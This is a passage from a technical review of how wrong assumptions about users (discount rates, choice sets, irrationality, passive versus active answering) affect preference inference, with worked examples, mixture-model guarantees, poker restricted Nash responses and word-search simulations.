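Limiting the size of the rewards doesn't help. If every reward is divided by 100, the same reversal occurs and no reward is larger than 2. Knowing more about the form of the preferences can help. For example, if only one step in the whole task carries a reward, the discount rate doesn't affect which policies are best, so a wrong rate does no harm under the looser standard.

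A nearly correct discount rate does not guarantee nearly correct preferences, although Skalse and Abate presumed in the 2022 paper that it would produce them. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, if they rank all policies the same way, to 1, if they rank them in opposite ways. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. The paper shows that the distance between the inferred and true reward functions isn't guaranteed to be below 0.5, however close the assumed discount rate is to the true one.

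A mistake about where the person thinks their actions lead has the same effect. On a slippery grid, for example, an attempt to move right might go straight right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for any of these moves. Another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for either diagonal, which also averages 1. A person who expects to slip will keep trying to move right under either function. If the system believes the person expects firm ground, it infers that they like going straight right, even if their real reward function is the second one, which penalises that move.

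Skalse and Abate also proved that no continuous user model, softmax included, can guarantee a small error in the inferred preferences whenever behaviour is close to the model's predictions. Under softmax with β = 1, a person who values yes 0.01 more than no says yes 50.25 per cent of the time. A person who values yes 0.01 less than no says it 49.75 per cent of the time, so people with opposite preferences can behave almost identically.

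This example also shows why the two research groups reach different conclusions. Hong and colleagues measure error by squared distance, which is only 0.0004 between 0.01 and −0.01. On Skalse and Abate's measure, the distance between them is 1, the maximum. Skalse and Abate object that squared distance can be tiny between opposite preferences and large between equivalent ones. Their criticism is fair, although a person who is nearly indifferent also loses little when the system gets the sign wrong.

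The assumptions differ too. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one θ fits the data best under the correct model, which excludes the compensating rewards in the detour example. Skalse and Abate allow all reward functions and look at the worst case. The practical risk therefore depends on how many kinds of preference the system considers. There is much less room for compensating rewards in a word search with a fixed list of targets than in a robot that can attach any reward to any movement.

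### Wrong assumptions about the available options

The effect of a wrong choice set, the options the system thinks a person chose from, varies just as much. Freedman and colleagues proved that such errors can cancel out on average. Suppose the person would choose the same thing from either of two sets, and each set is equally likely to be the real one while the system assumes the other. Any loss in one case then equals the gain in the other, so the system does as well on average as one with the right set.

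Other errors reverse the inference. Suppose a person sees only two routes, one crossing nine squares of lava and the other ten, and takes the one with nine. If the system's model wrongly lists the options as nine, five and one, the person appears to have chosen the route with the most lava. In a softmax model with β = 1, where each square is worth either +1 or −1, the choice then multiplies the odds that the person likes lava by about 3,000. With the correct options, it would have multiplied the odds that they dislike lava by 2.7.

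Freedman and colleagues tested randomly generated choice sets in four grid worlds. They measured regret, the reward the robot lost by assuming the wrong set. Regret was highest when the person had overlooked the best option and had options the robot didn't know about, as in the lava example.

| Error in the assumed choice set | Mean regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| **Both sets contain the best option, but each also has options the other lacks** | −0.001 | 1.2 |
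| **The robot's set contains all the person's options, plus a better one** | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| **The robot's set contains a better option but lacks some of the person's** | 2.06 | 24.7 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the high average comes from a few very bad cases. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming a large choice set. In the lava example, adding the ten-square route to the system's set reduces the factor of 3,000 to about 800. The system still draws the wrong conclusion because it doesn't account for the person having missed the better routes.

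### Wrong assumptions about irrationality

The simulations in *Human irrationality* suggest that a system's errors about how people are irrational hinder preference inference more than the irrationality itself. The simulated people were short-sighted, over-optimistic, too confident of their control over chance, or biased in other ways. Assuming softmax choice for all of them harmed inference far more than switching from one known bias to another did. The assumption could even make the system's inferences worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior.

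A system can learn more about a user's preferences when the user is irrational than when they are perfectly rational, provided it models the irrationality correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged much the same way whatever their preferences, so the system learned almost nothing about them. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would swerve off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Watching that driver gave the system about half the information it needed to identify the preferences.

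The system did not even need to assume exactly the right kind of bias. When the simulated person ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps but the system assumed a steep discount rate, or the reverse, the system still did better than it did with the softmax default. The worst-case theorems therefore seem less alarming for designers who can identify the main way their users depart from the standard model. However, each simulated person had only one known bias, and real people may combine several.

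### Better predictions, worse inferences

A user model that predicts behaviour better can still lead to less accurate inferences about preferences. Milli and Dragan constructed a small example of this with nine observations. In the version below, a person wants either A or B and presses the left, middle or right button. The system initially treats A and B as equally likely.

| What the person wants | Button pressed | Times observed | Probability in model 1 | Probability in model 2 |
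|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Left | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| **A** | Middle | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **B** | Middle | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| **B** | Right | 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The predictive likelihood is the probability that a model assigns to all the button presses, given what the person wants. It is (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³ for model 1 and (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵ for model 2, so model 1 predicts the behaviour better, with a likelihood four times as high.

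The inferential likelihood is the probability that the system gives to the true preferences after seeing each press and applying Bayes' rule. Left always identifies A and right always identifies B, so only the three middle presses matter. With model 1, a middle press leaves the odds even, so the inferential likelihood is (1/2)³ = 1/8 = 0.125. With model 2, a middle press gives A a probability of 1/3 and B a probability of 2/3. The person wanted A once and B twice, so the result is (1/3) × (2/3)² = 4/27 ≈ 0.148. The paper prints (2/3)³, which would reverse the comparison, but only two observations contribute that factor.

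Model 2 therefore predicts responses worse than model 1 but infers preferences slightly better. This is possible because any model's predictive likelihood, multiplied by the prior probability of the preferences, equals its inferential likelihood multiplied by the overall probability it gives the responses. A model can predict much better by matching the overall frequency of responses, which doesn't help distinguish one preference from another. Model 1 is 4.7 times better than model 2 at predicting how often people press each button.

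The example also depends on a wrong prior. The system assumes even odds, but B is the true preference in six of the nine cases, and model 2's error happens to compensate for this. With prior odds of two to one for B, model 1, which matches the observed frequencies exactly, scores 0.148 and model 2 scores 0.128, so the better predictor is also better at inference. A designer who sees poor inferences should therefore check the prior before replacing the user model.

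Fitting a model directly for inference avoids the problem in principle, but Milli and Dragan note that this is harder because Bayes' rule requires a sum over all possible preferences. Fitting the model this way also requires examples in which the true preferences are known. Learning the preferences and the user model together from the same behaviour does not remove the need for these examples. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner favouring the simplest joint explanation always has degenerate solutions available, which fit the behaviour but get the preferences wrong.

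To choose a user model, a designer therefore needs some users whose preferences are known independently, such as participants assigned a goal by an experimenter. Milli and Dragan had such data and found that a mixture model that fitted people's behaviour much better did not improve the robot's inferences.

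## Theory: how a mixture of user models hedges, and at what price

A designer who can't tell whether users will be passive or active can give the system both user models and let the users' answers determine each model's weight. Peltola and colleagues built such a mixture for the word-search game.

### Building the mixture

The passive model comes first. Each word has a list of numbers, x, that describes its meaning, and the user's preferences θ are a list of weights of the same length. Multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results gives the word's relevance score, x·θ. A passive user says yes with probability

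P_passive(yes | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x·θ))

With the scores Peltola and colleagues used in their simulations, this probability is 98 per cent for the target, 50 per cent for a word with half the maximum similarity to it, and 2 per cent for an unrelated word.

The active model looks one question ahead. For each possible answer y, the modelled user does the following:

1. Predict how a passive-model system would update its beliefs after that answer.
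2. Work out the probability p_k(y) that Thompson sampling would then pick word k for the next question.
3. Value the answer at the average relevance score of the next word, Q(y) = Σ p_k(y) × (x_k·θ).

The softmax rule turns these values into a probability:

P_active(yes | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (Q(yes) − Q(no))))

The current word's relevance doesn't count towards Q, because the system has already asked about that word and the user's answer can't change that. In the simulations β was 20, so if answering yes raises the average score of the next word by 0.2 compared with answering no, the modelled user says yes 98 per cent of the time.

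The mixture is the weighted sum of the two:

P(y | θ, α) = (1 − α) × P_passive(y | θ) + α × P_active(y | θ)

The system starts with a uniform prior on the mixing weight α, written Beta(1,1), under which every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After each answer it updates its beliefs about θ and α together:

P(θ, α | y) ∝ P(y | θ, α) × P(θ, α)

The sign ∝ means that the system still has to rescale the results so that they add up to one.

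The system should make the two updates jointly because what an answer reveals about the user's strategy depends on what the user wants. In the earlier word-game example, a passive user says yes with probability 0.90 if the target is close and 0.06 if it is further off. For an active user, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.90. If the system starts with even odds on both the target's distance and the user's type, a yes makes it 66 per cent sure that the target is close and 66 per cent sure that the user is active. Learning later that the target is further off would raise the probability that the user was active to 94 per cent, while learning that it is close would lower it to 51 per cent.

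The active user in this mixture plans as if the system had a passive user model, but the real system uses the mixture. A user who planned for the mixture would fit neither user model exactly.

### Making it computable

The posterior over θ and α has no exact formula. Peltola and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable combination of values and fits a multivariate normal distribution (a bell curve in several dimensions) with the same curvature at that point. A normal distribution covers all real numbers, but α must lie between 0 and 1, so they fit it to ln(α / (1 − α)), which can take any real value.

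The active model also needs the probability of every possible next word, whereas ordinary Thompson sampling needs only one random draw. The program estimates these probabilities by drawing many samples from the bell curve, and it has to do this for both answers.

Planning further ahead is harder. With K words and a horizon of T questions, each answer leads to K^T possible futures, or 100 million for 100 words and four questions. Peltola and colleagues replace the many next words with one "virtual arm", an average weighted by how likely the system is to ask about each word. Then only the user's yes-or-no choices branch, which leaves 2^(T−1) futures, or eight for four questions. They use a horizon of one question in most of their experiments, partly because they doubt that people can predict a system's behaviour much further ahead.

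The bell curve is probably the weakest of these approximations. With a mixture, two separate explanations can both remain plausible, such as "the target is close and the user is reporting" and "the target is further off and the user is steering". A single bell curve centred on one of them can miss the other. Hong and colleagues' proof that small errors in a user model stay small also assumes log-concavity, which a mixture may not satisfy because the sum of two log-concave functions can have two peaks.

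### One type per user, or one per answer

A mixture can mean that each user is passive or active throughout, or that the same user sometimes reports and sometimes steers. If each user has one fixed type, the probability of a whole series of T answers is

(1 − w) × P_passive(y₁ … y_T) + w × P_active(y₁ … y_T)

where w is the prior probability that the user is active. If the user may switch at each answer, the system takes the weighted sum for every answer separately and then multiplies the results. Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, call the fixed-type version a Bayesian mixture and the per-answer version an elementwise mixture.

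If each user has a fixed type, the weight α is a belief about which type the user is, and it usually moves towards 0 or 1 as answers accumulate. If users can switch type between answers, α is the share of answers that are attempts to steer, so it can settle at any value between 0 and 1. Peltola and colleagues' formula is the switching version, although their supplement describes the posterior of α as a belief over two possible models of the user. Milli and Dragan fitted both versions to people's behaviour, calling the fixed version a "demonstration mixture" and the switching version an "action mixture".

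An example with two arms shows where the versions differ. One arm is better, and the system initially considers each arm equally likely to be the better one. A passive user says yes with probability 0.7 when asked about the better arm and 0.3 when asked about the worse one. An active user says yes only to the better arm. The table gives the probability that arm 1 is better after some answers about arm 1. The fixed-type mixture starts with w = 0.5, and the per-answer mixture starts with a uniform prior on α.

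| Answers about arm 1 | Passive model | Active model | Fixed-type mixture | Per-answer mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Yes** | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| **Yes, no** | 0.50 | No hypothesis left | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Yes, no, yes** | 0.70 | No hypothesis left | 0.70 | 0.81 |

After a single yes, the mixtures give (0.7 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.85, which is too low if the user is active and too high if the user is passive. That yes also gives no information about the user's type, because both kinds of user say yes half the time when the system has no evidence yet about which arm is better. The system has to ask again before it can tell them apart.

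If the user then says no to the same arm, the fixed-type mixture's weight on the active type falls to zero, because an always-active user would never contradict themselves. From then on, the system behaves as if it had only the passive model. The per-answer mixture only lowers its average α from 0.50 to 0.35, because the user may have steered once and reported once. It therefore still treats the third answer as a possible signal, and reaches 0.81, compared with 0.70 for the fixed-type mixture.

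A yes followed by a no rules out the active type completely only because this active user never gives a wrong answer. If an active user answered wrongly one time in a hundred, the same two answers would favour the passive type by 21 to 1.

### What the mixture guarantees

The standard guarantee for a mixture concerns its predictions, measured by log loss. If a model assigned probability p to the answer the user then gave, its log loss for that answer is −ln p. This loss is zero when p = 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The losses over a session add up to −ln of the probability that the model assigned to the whole series of answers.

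For fixed types, the guarantee takes two lines. Write M for the probability that the mixture gives to the series. Since M is a sum of two terms and neither is negative,

M ≥ w × P_active(y₁ … y_T)

−ln M ≤ −ln P_active(y₁ … y_T) + ln(1/w)

The mixture's total loss therefore exceeds the active model's by at most ln(1/w), and the passive model's by at most ln(1/(1 − w)). With equal weights, both limits are ln 2, or about 0.69. As Koolen and de Rooij point out, the mixture's total loss also can't be lower than the better model's, because the probability it assigns to the data is a weighted average of the two models' probabilities.

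This holds for any series of answers, whatever the user is really like. The limit applies to the whole session, so over 30 answers it averages 0.023 per answer. In the two-arm example, the mixture reaches the limit after "yes, no", because the passive model gave that pair a probability of 0.21 and the mixture gave it half that, 0.105.

The per-answer version has a larger excess loss. Its probability for the series is a sum over every way of dividing the T answers between the two models. The term that assigns every answer to the active model equals α^T times the probability of the series under that model. With a uniform prior on α, the average of α^T is 1/(T + 1), so the excess loss relative to the active model is at most ln(T + 1), or 3.4 for 30 answers. By symmetry, the same limit applies relative to the passive model.

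The result also applies to the best fixed α chosen in hindsight. *Beating the Best Constant Rebalancing Portfolio in Long-Term Investment* (2025) gives this result for an investor, where the weights are the shares of money in each asset. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) shows that the excess grows only about half as fast with Jeffreys' prior, which favours weights near 0 and 1. With this prior, the excess over a pure model is at most 2.3 for 30 answers.

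A designer might also expect users to report at first and start steering once they understand the system. Koolen and de Rooij's general rule is that a mixture loses at most ln(1/q) relative to any sequence of models to which it gave prior probability q. If the prior allows a 5 per cent chance of a change of type after each answer, the mixture loses at most 5.1 relative to a sequence with a single change over 30 answers.

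| What the mixture allows for | Comparison | Largest excess loss over 30 answers |
|---|---|---|
| **One type throughout, equal weights** | The better pure model | 0.69 |
| **A type for each answer, uniform prior on α** | The best fixed α, including 0 and 1 | 3.4 |
| **A 5 per cent chance of changing type after each answer** | The best sequence with one change | 5.1 |

A more flexible mixture is worth using only if users need it and sessions are long. Suppose the system already knows which arm is better, and a user steers in half of their answers. This user says yes to the better arm 85 per cent of the time, while the passive model predicts 70 per cent. This error adds an average of 0.061 per answer to the passive model's loss. The per-answer mixture has an extra loss of at most ln(T + 1) over T answers, so it is sure to have made up for that loss only after about 70 answers. The actual extra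 loss is often lower.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee does not limit errors of inference. In the two-arm example, every model predicted the first yes with probability 0.5, so all had the same log loss, but their conclusions about arm 1 ranged from 0.70 to 1.00.

The guarantee doesn't cover reward either, because it compares the mixture with a passive or active model on the same questions and answers. A system with a different user model would have asked different questions, and an active user would have answered them differently. A system that used the passive model from the start might have found the target faster or more slowly than the mixture did, and we can't tell which from the log loss on the mixture's questions.

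Both candidates may still be wrong. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that the posterior then concentrates around the candidates with the smallest KL divergence from the real behaviour. Jewson (2026) reviews the consequences in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*. More data generally doesn't correct the error, and the system's stated uncertainty becomes unreliable. For example, a range that should contain the best-fitting value 95 per cent of the time may do so much less often.

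Suppose a user says yes to every question. After a yes to each arm, the fixed-type mixture gives the active type probability 0 and the passive type probability 1. Every further yes to arm 1 then multiplies the odds that arm 1 is better by 7/3. If the system has asked about arm 1 five more times than about arm 2, the odds are 69 to 1, even though the answers contain no information. Thompson sampling makes this worse because it asks more often about the arm currently rated better. The mixture is still within 0.69 of the passive model, but the passive model has the same error.

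A posterior can also concentrate on one of two equally bad models. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) considers two models, which predict yes 20 and 80 per cent of the time, when the real rate is 50 per cent. Each yes multiplies the odds on the 80 per cent model by four, and each no divides them by four. After 100 answers, there is a 37 per cent chance that one answer leads the other by at least ten. The odds then favour one model by at least a million to one, although neither is closer to the truth.

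In this example the problem disappears if the candidates include all the rates in between. The paper notes that a Bayesian learner is guaranteed to learn as fast as it would with a correct model only if its set of candidates is convex, meaning that any average of candidates is also a candidate. This is an argument for the per-answer mixture, which includes every average of the passive and active models for a given θ. With α = 0.5, it would predict the real rate exactly. But averaging doesn't help with a user outside the range of the two models, like the one who always says yes. Milli and Dragan suspect that people also fall outside the range of their two models, because a blend of reporting and teaching explained only part of the gap between their simulations and their data from people.

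Jewson describes several remedies, including tempering, which raises the probability of each answer to a power below 1 before applying Bayes' rule. With a power of one half, odds of 69 to 1 become 8 to 1. Tempering therefore slows the system's move toward the wrong conclusion but doesn't change its direction. The system also can't simply learn the right power from the data. In the regression experiments in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, a standard Bayesian method for doing this failed when the model was wrong.

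### The price in the block game

We can return to the block game from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, to calculate how much reward a system loses by hedging. When goal A has a prior probability of 0.2, the two systems differ only in how they respond to the ambiguous move, a block at the side, which only the active-model system treats as a request for A.

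Let q be the probability that the system responds to the ambiguous move as an active-model system would. Given the four payoffs worked out earlier, the pair earns an average of 1.6 + 0.4q if the user is active and 1.6 − 0.4q if the user is passive. At q = 0.5, these averages are 1.8 and 1.4, each 0.2 less than the pair would earn if the system used the correct model for that user. Whether this loss is acceptable depends on the designer's priorities.

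| Rule for choosing q | q | Payoff with an active user | Payoff with a passive user |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Worst case: make the lower payoff as high as possible** | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| **Bayesian, if more than half of users are active** | 1 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| **Bayesian, if fewer than half are active** | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| **Minimax regret: make the largest loss from not knowing the user's type as small as possible** | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

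The worst-case rule again picks the passive model, so it doesn't hedge. The minimax-regret rule hedges because it also counts as a loss the 0.4 that an active user would miss out on.

A mixture user model implements the Bayesian rule, which maximises the average payoff and never needs to randomise. If the system assigns probability w to the user being active, a block at the side raises its probability of goal A from 0.2 to 1/(3 − 2w). The system's response changes when this probability passes one half, which happens at w = 0.5. In this game, a mixture with w = 0.4 therefore acts exactly like a passive-model system, and one with w = 0.6 acts exactly like an active-model system.

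For other priors b below one third, the threshold is w = (1 − 3b)/(1 − b), and the minimax-regret rule sets q to 2b/(1 − b).

| Prior probability of goal A | Share of active users above which the active response pays | q under minimax regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 78 per cent | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| **0.2** | 50 per cent | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| **0.3** | 14 per cent | 0.86 | 0.09 |

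These losses are for a single round with a new user, but if the same user plays many rounds, the system can learn w and avoid further losses. Suppose the user's type is fixed, the goal is drawn afresh each round, and the system learns the goal afterwards. If the goal was B, a user who placed a block at the side must be passive, and one who placed it on top is more likely to be active. A system that starts at w = 0.5 and breaks ties in favour of the passive model loses 0.5 in total on average with either type of user, however many rounds they play. A system that responded half and half would lose 0.2 in every round.

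Asking can also yield a higher payoff than guessing. Suppose the system can ask which shape the user wants after an ambiguous move, but loses 0.3 points each time it asks, and the user answers honestly. The ambiguous move occurs in 20 per cent of rounds with an active user and 60 per cent with a passive one. The average payoffs are 1.94 and 1.82, both better than with the half-and-half response. With a passive user, asking beats the pure passive model whenever the question takes away less than two thirds of a point.

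Lazarski and Fernández Fisac would object that such averages undervalue the active model. They argue that an active-model system responds more to what the user does, whether or not its user model is accurate, and so gives the user more control over the outcome. In this game, the payoff of 1.2 for a passive user holds only if the user never learns the code. If the user learns it, the payoff rises to 2.0, so the case for the active model is strongest where people use the same system often and can see how it responds.

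### Lowering confidence instead of naming an alternative

A mixture protects only against the alternatives the designer has thought of. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) instead keeps a single model of the person and lets the system learn how far to trust it. The system is a small drone that has to fly across a room without hitting someone walking there. It predicts the person's steps with the softmax rule, assuming they are taking the most direct route to a known destination.

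Fisac and colleagues treat the optimality parameter β as a measure of how well the model has been predicting, with high values meaning good predictions, whereas most researchers treat it as a property of the person. After every observed movement, the drone uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of about ten possible values of β. Between observations it lets these probabilities drift back towards equality, so that old evidence fades and confidence can recover. When the probability shifts to low values of β, the predicted positions spread out, and the drone has to leave more room to keep the chance of a collision below 1 per cent.

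Confidence falls much faster than it rises. Suppose β has only two possible values, 0.05 and 10, and at each step the person chooses between two moves, one worth 1 more than the other. One step in the worse direction divides the odds on the high value by about 10,700. A step in the better direction multiplies them by only 1.95, so it takes 14 good steps to make up for one bad one. The drift back towards equality shortens this recovery.

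Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated the drone's flights around them. They compared the adaptive system with systems that fixed β at 0.05 or 10.

- When people walked straight to a known destination, adapting β brought no loss of safety or speed.
- When people stepped around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, the adaptive drone generally kept further away from them than either of the others did, and it also reached its own destination sooner.
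- When people walked to a destination missing from the drone's list, all three systems kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster.

This is good evidence that a system can cope with an error nobody listed in advance. But the method assumes that the person isn't reacting to the drone, so the user model is passive at every value of β. If the user were active, the method would treat their steering as noise. After a yes in the word-game example, the passive model alone gives a 94 per cent probability that the target is close. Mixing it with a model of a user who answers at random (β = 0) lowers this to 71 per cent, and mixing it equally with the active model lowers it to 66 per cent. Both hedges remove most of the overconfidence. They differ later, because an active model can extract information from deliberate signals, while a low β only discounts them.

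The two methods are compatible. Fisac and colleagues also describe learning β together with other features of the person, such as their destination or whether a driver is distracted, cautious or aggressive. A designer could treat whether the user is passive or active as another such feature, and use a low β for users who fit neither model.

### Restricted Nash responses

Poker researchers faced the same problem when modelling opponents. A best response to a model of how someone plays wins the most money if the model is right, but can lose heavily if it isn't. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) proposed the restricted Nash response, which hedges against every possible error at once. The method assumes an opponent who follows the model with probability p and is otherwise free to play anything. It then computes an equilibrium of this altered game,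 in which neither side can gain by changing strategy. At p = 1 the result is the best response to the model, and at p = 0 it is an ordinary equilibrium strategy that doesn't use the model.

Suppose a restricted Nash response loses ε, relative to the value of the game, against its worst possible opponent. Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy with a worst-case loss of ε or less earns more against the model. The restricted Nash response already loses the full ε to the free part of the imagined opponent. An equally safe strategy would lose no more than that to the free part, so if it also earned more against the model, it would do better against the imagined opponent as a whole. That is impossible because the restricted Nash response is already the best reply to that opponent. Varying p therefore gives the best available trade-offs between exploiting the model and staying safe if it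 is wrong.

They tested this in two-player limit Texas Hold'em, measuring winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. On this scale, a player who always folds loses 750. For the restricted responses, they chose p so that the worst-case loss was about 100. The averages below cover the same eight opponents, including the one in the model.

| Strategy | Winnings against the modelled program | Average over all eight |
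|---|---|---|
| **Best response to PsOpti4** | 137 | −129 |
| **Restricted response to PsOpti4** | 85 | 43 |
| **Best response to A60** | 2,170 | −142 |
| **Restricted response to A60** | 582 | 78 |
| **Near-equilibrium strategy, no model** | n/a | 56 |

PsOpti4 was a strong program, and A60 was a failed experiment with large weaknesses. The best response to each lost money on average, even counting its winnings against that program. The trade-off curve was strongly bent, so a hedge that gave up a small amount of the best response's winnings against the model removed most of the worst-case loss.

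Restricted responses also worked better in an adaptive player. Johanson and colleagues gave one program four restricted responses and another four best responses, and each program learned during play which of its four to use. Against two opponents that neither program had a model of, the program with restricted responses won more than the near-equilibrium strategy did, and the program with best responses did badly. So an adaptive system that learns which candidate fits can still benefit from responding cautiously to each one.

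The method needs a change before it suits users. In poker one player's gain is the other's loss, so the free part of the opponent plays to do as much damage as possible. A user who shares the system's aims doesn't, and a system that prepared for the most damaging user would be far too cautious. In the block game, one could take the active user as the model and restrict the free part to a choice between a passive and an active user. The worst-case user is then the passive one. With b = 0.2, each gain of 0.1 with an active user brings a loss of exactly 0.1 with a passive one, so the trade-off is a straight line, without the bend that kept the loss from hedging small in poker. The best response jumps from q = 0 to q = 1 as p passes one half, the same threshold that the Bayesian rule gave for w.

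## Simulation experiments that pair each kind of user with each kind of system

A simulation can measure the reward that a mixture collects, which the log-loss guarantee does not cover. When a program plays the user, researchers can pair the same user with each system and compare the results. Peltola and colleagues did this with the word-search game, using two kinds of user and three kinds of system.

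### How the word search worked

In each run, the program drew 100 candidate words at random from a pool of 10,000 and made one the target. The system then asked 30 questions. Each word's meaning was described by ten numbers, condensed from a standard set of 300 that another program had learned from news articles.

Each simulated user answered according to either the passive or the active model, with an optimality parameter of 20 for the active user. The system used the passive model, the active model, or a mixture of the two with a learned weight. Each pairing of user and system ran 100 searches. In each search, all pairings started from the same question, so a lucky first question could not favor one of them.

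The researchers scored the pairings with two measures. One, the expected cumulative reward, adds up the true relevance of the words the system asked about. The system can't observe this total, because it receives only the user's answers. Counting yeses would have been misleading, because an active user sometimes says yes to a poor match.

The other score, the concordance index, is the probability that the system ranks two randomly chosen words in the right order of relevance. It is 0.5 for a system that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. A system that finds the target early and keeps asking about it will collect a lot of reward, but it may still rank the other 99 words badly, which would lower its concordance index.

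### The six pairings

| | Passive-model system | Active-model system | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passive user** | The baseline | Markedly worse than the baseline | Close to the baseline |
| **Active user** | Better than the baseline | The best result | Close to the best result |

The four pairings without a mixture came out in the order that Milli and Dragan's theorem predicts. The theorem did not guarantee this result, because it assumes systems that respond perfectly to the user they expect, while these systems chose questions by Thompson sampling and approximated their posteriors.

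An active user paired with an active-model system scored highest on both measures. This pair found good words sooner and also learned more about the words, since its concordance index rose faster than in the other pairings and was still higher after 30 questions.

A passive user did badly with the active-model system, and a small calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose the system asks about a poor match. A yes would raise the average relevance score of the next word by 0.2 under hypothesis A and lower it by 0.2 under hypothesis B. With β = 20, the active model predicts a no with a probability of 2 per cent under A and 98 per cent under B, so a single no multiplies the odds on B by 55. But a passive user says no to a poor match under either hypothesis, so the answer contains almost no information about which is correct. The system still assigns B a probability close to 1 and chooses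 its next question on that basis.

The mixture avoided this loss, performing about as well as the system with the right model for either kind of user. Peltola and colleagues reported only "possibly a small decrease". So 30 answers were enough for the mixture to learn how to interpret each user's responses. The comparison favours the mixture in one respect, since each simulated user behaved exactly as one of the mixture's two candidate models predicted.

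### Where steering a passive-model system helps

How much an active user gains with a passive-model system depends on how many words are relevant. The researchers tested a sparse setting, where only words close to the target are relevant, and a dense setting, where many words are somewhat relevant.

| Similarity of the word to the target | Chance of a yes from a passive user, sparse | Chance of a yes from a passive user, dense |
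|---|---|---|
| **0 (unrelated)** | 2 per cent | 12 per cent |
| **0.1** | 4 per cent | 20 per cent |
| **0.3** | 17 per cent | 45 per cent |
| **0.5** | 50 per cent | 73 per cent |
| **1 (the target)** | 98 per cent | 98 per cent |

(These percentages follow from the relevance formula and the constants the researchers chose for each setting.)

Steering a passive-model system improved only slightly on plain reporting in the dense setting, but more in the sparse setting. The table suggests why. Early in a sparse search, a passive user says no to nearly every word, so the system learns little about where to look. An active user can say yes to a word with a similarity of 0.3 to steer the system towards better ones. In the dense setting, a passive user already says yes to such a word almost half the time.

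If this explanation is right, people gain most from steering when they are looking for something rare, such as one particular article in a large archive. Someone choosing among many acceptable films can get good results by answering plainly.

The results followed the same pattern with two other collections: 4,898 white wines described by 11 chemical measurements, and 340 leaves described by 14 features of shape and texture. These collections stand in for recommendation and image search.

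### Longer plans, noisier users and more words

Peltola and colleagues also tested active users who planned two, three or four questions ahead instead of one, each with a system that assumed the right number. Performance improved modestly, mostly between one question and three or four, which differed little from each other. Planning one question ahead therefore gives most of the benefit in this task. The tests did not include mismatched pairings, such as a user who plans one question ahead and a system that assumes four.

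Increasing the number of candidate words from 100 to 500 didn't change the pattern.

Noise mattered much more. If a yes would raise the average score of the next word by 0.2, an active user says yes with these probabilities:

| Optimality parameter β | Chance of giving the better answer |
|---|---|
| **20** | 98 per cent |
| **10** | 88 per cent |
| **5** | 73 per cent |
| **1** | 55 per cent |

In an earlier version of the study, the simulated users had a β of 10, and lowering it to 5 made little difference. At β = 1 the ranking no longer held, and a passive user did better than an active one. The theorem's middle inequality doesn't apply to an active user this unreliable, who would be better off answering the question literally.

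A system facing this user should still use the active model, because even at β = 1, the active-model system did better with an active user than the passive-model system did. A person who can't predict the system well should stop steering, but if the person steers anyway, the system should allow for it.

### Simulated users that fit the system's own models

When the simulated active user is paired with the system that uses the passive model, the user's model of that system is exactly right, which no person's would be. The gain from steering in these experiments is therefore close to the most that a user looking one question ahead could achieve, and people with a vaguer idea of the system will probably gain less.

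The systems also had an advantage because their candidate models were the same formulas that generated the users' answers, usually with the same β. In a supplementary run, the system used a β of 5 when the user's was 10, and in the earlier version the system had to estimate β. But no simulated user steered by a different rule.

Averaging helps only when the user's behaviour lies between the two models' predictions, which can depend on the word. Suppose a user always steers with a β of 1 while the system assumes 20, and a yes would again raise the next word's average score by 0.2. This user says yes 55 per cent of the time. If the current word has a relevance of 12 per cent, the two models predict 12 and 98 per cent, so the mixture can match the real figure. If the relevance is 90 per cent, they predict 90 and 98 per cent, both too high, so the mixture treats a no as far stronger evidence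 than it is.

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) simulates users who forget, paired with a system whose model of them can't be wrong in form. The user has to look at an object at one end of a T-shaped maze, remember it, and walk to the matching object at the other end. At every step, the user has a fixed chance of forgetting the object. The user knows this and plans around it, so behaviour that looks irrational from outside is sensible given the user's beliefs.

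With perfect memory, the user looked once and went straight to the goal. With a 40 per cent chance of forgetting at each step, the user would still remember what it saw in a single look after three steps only 22 per cent of the time, and it learned to look for longer before setting off. At 70 per cent, it sometimes turned back to check again, and at 100 per cent, it guessed without looking.

The system had to infer the rate of forgetting from the user's movements. It kept a set of candidate rates and, for each one, a set of guesses about what the user currently remembered. It gave more weight to those that made the latest movement likely. After 45 steps the average error had fallen by 90 per cent, and after 100 steps it was below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. A simulated assistant then used these estimates to decide how to help. It mostly left alone users with good memories, reminded moderately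 forgetful ones of what they had seen, and told the most forgetful ones where to go.

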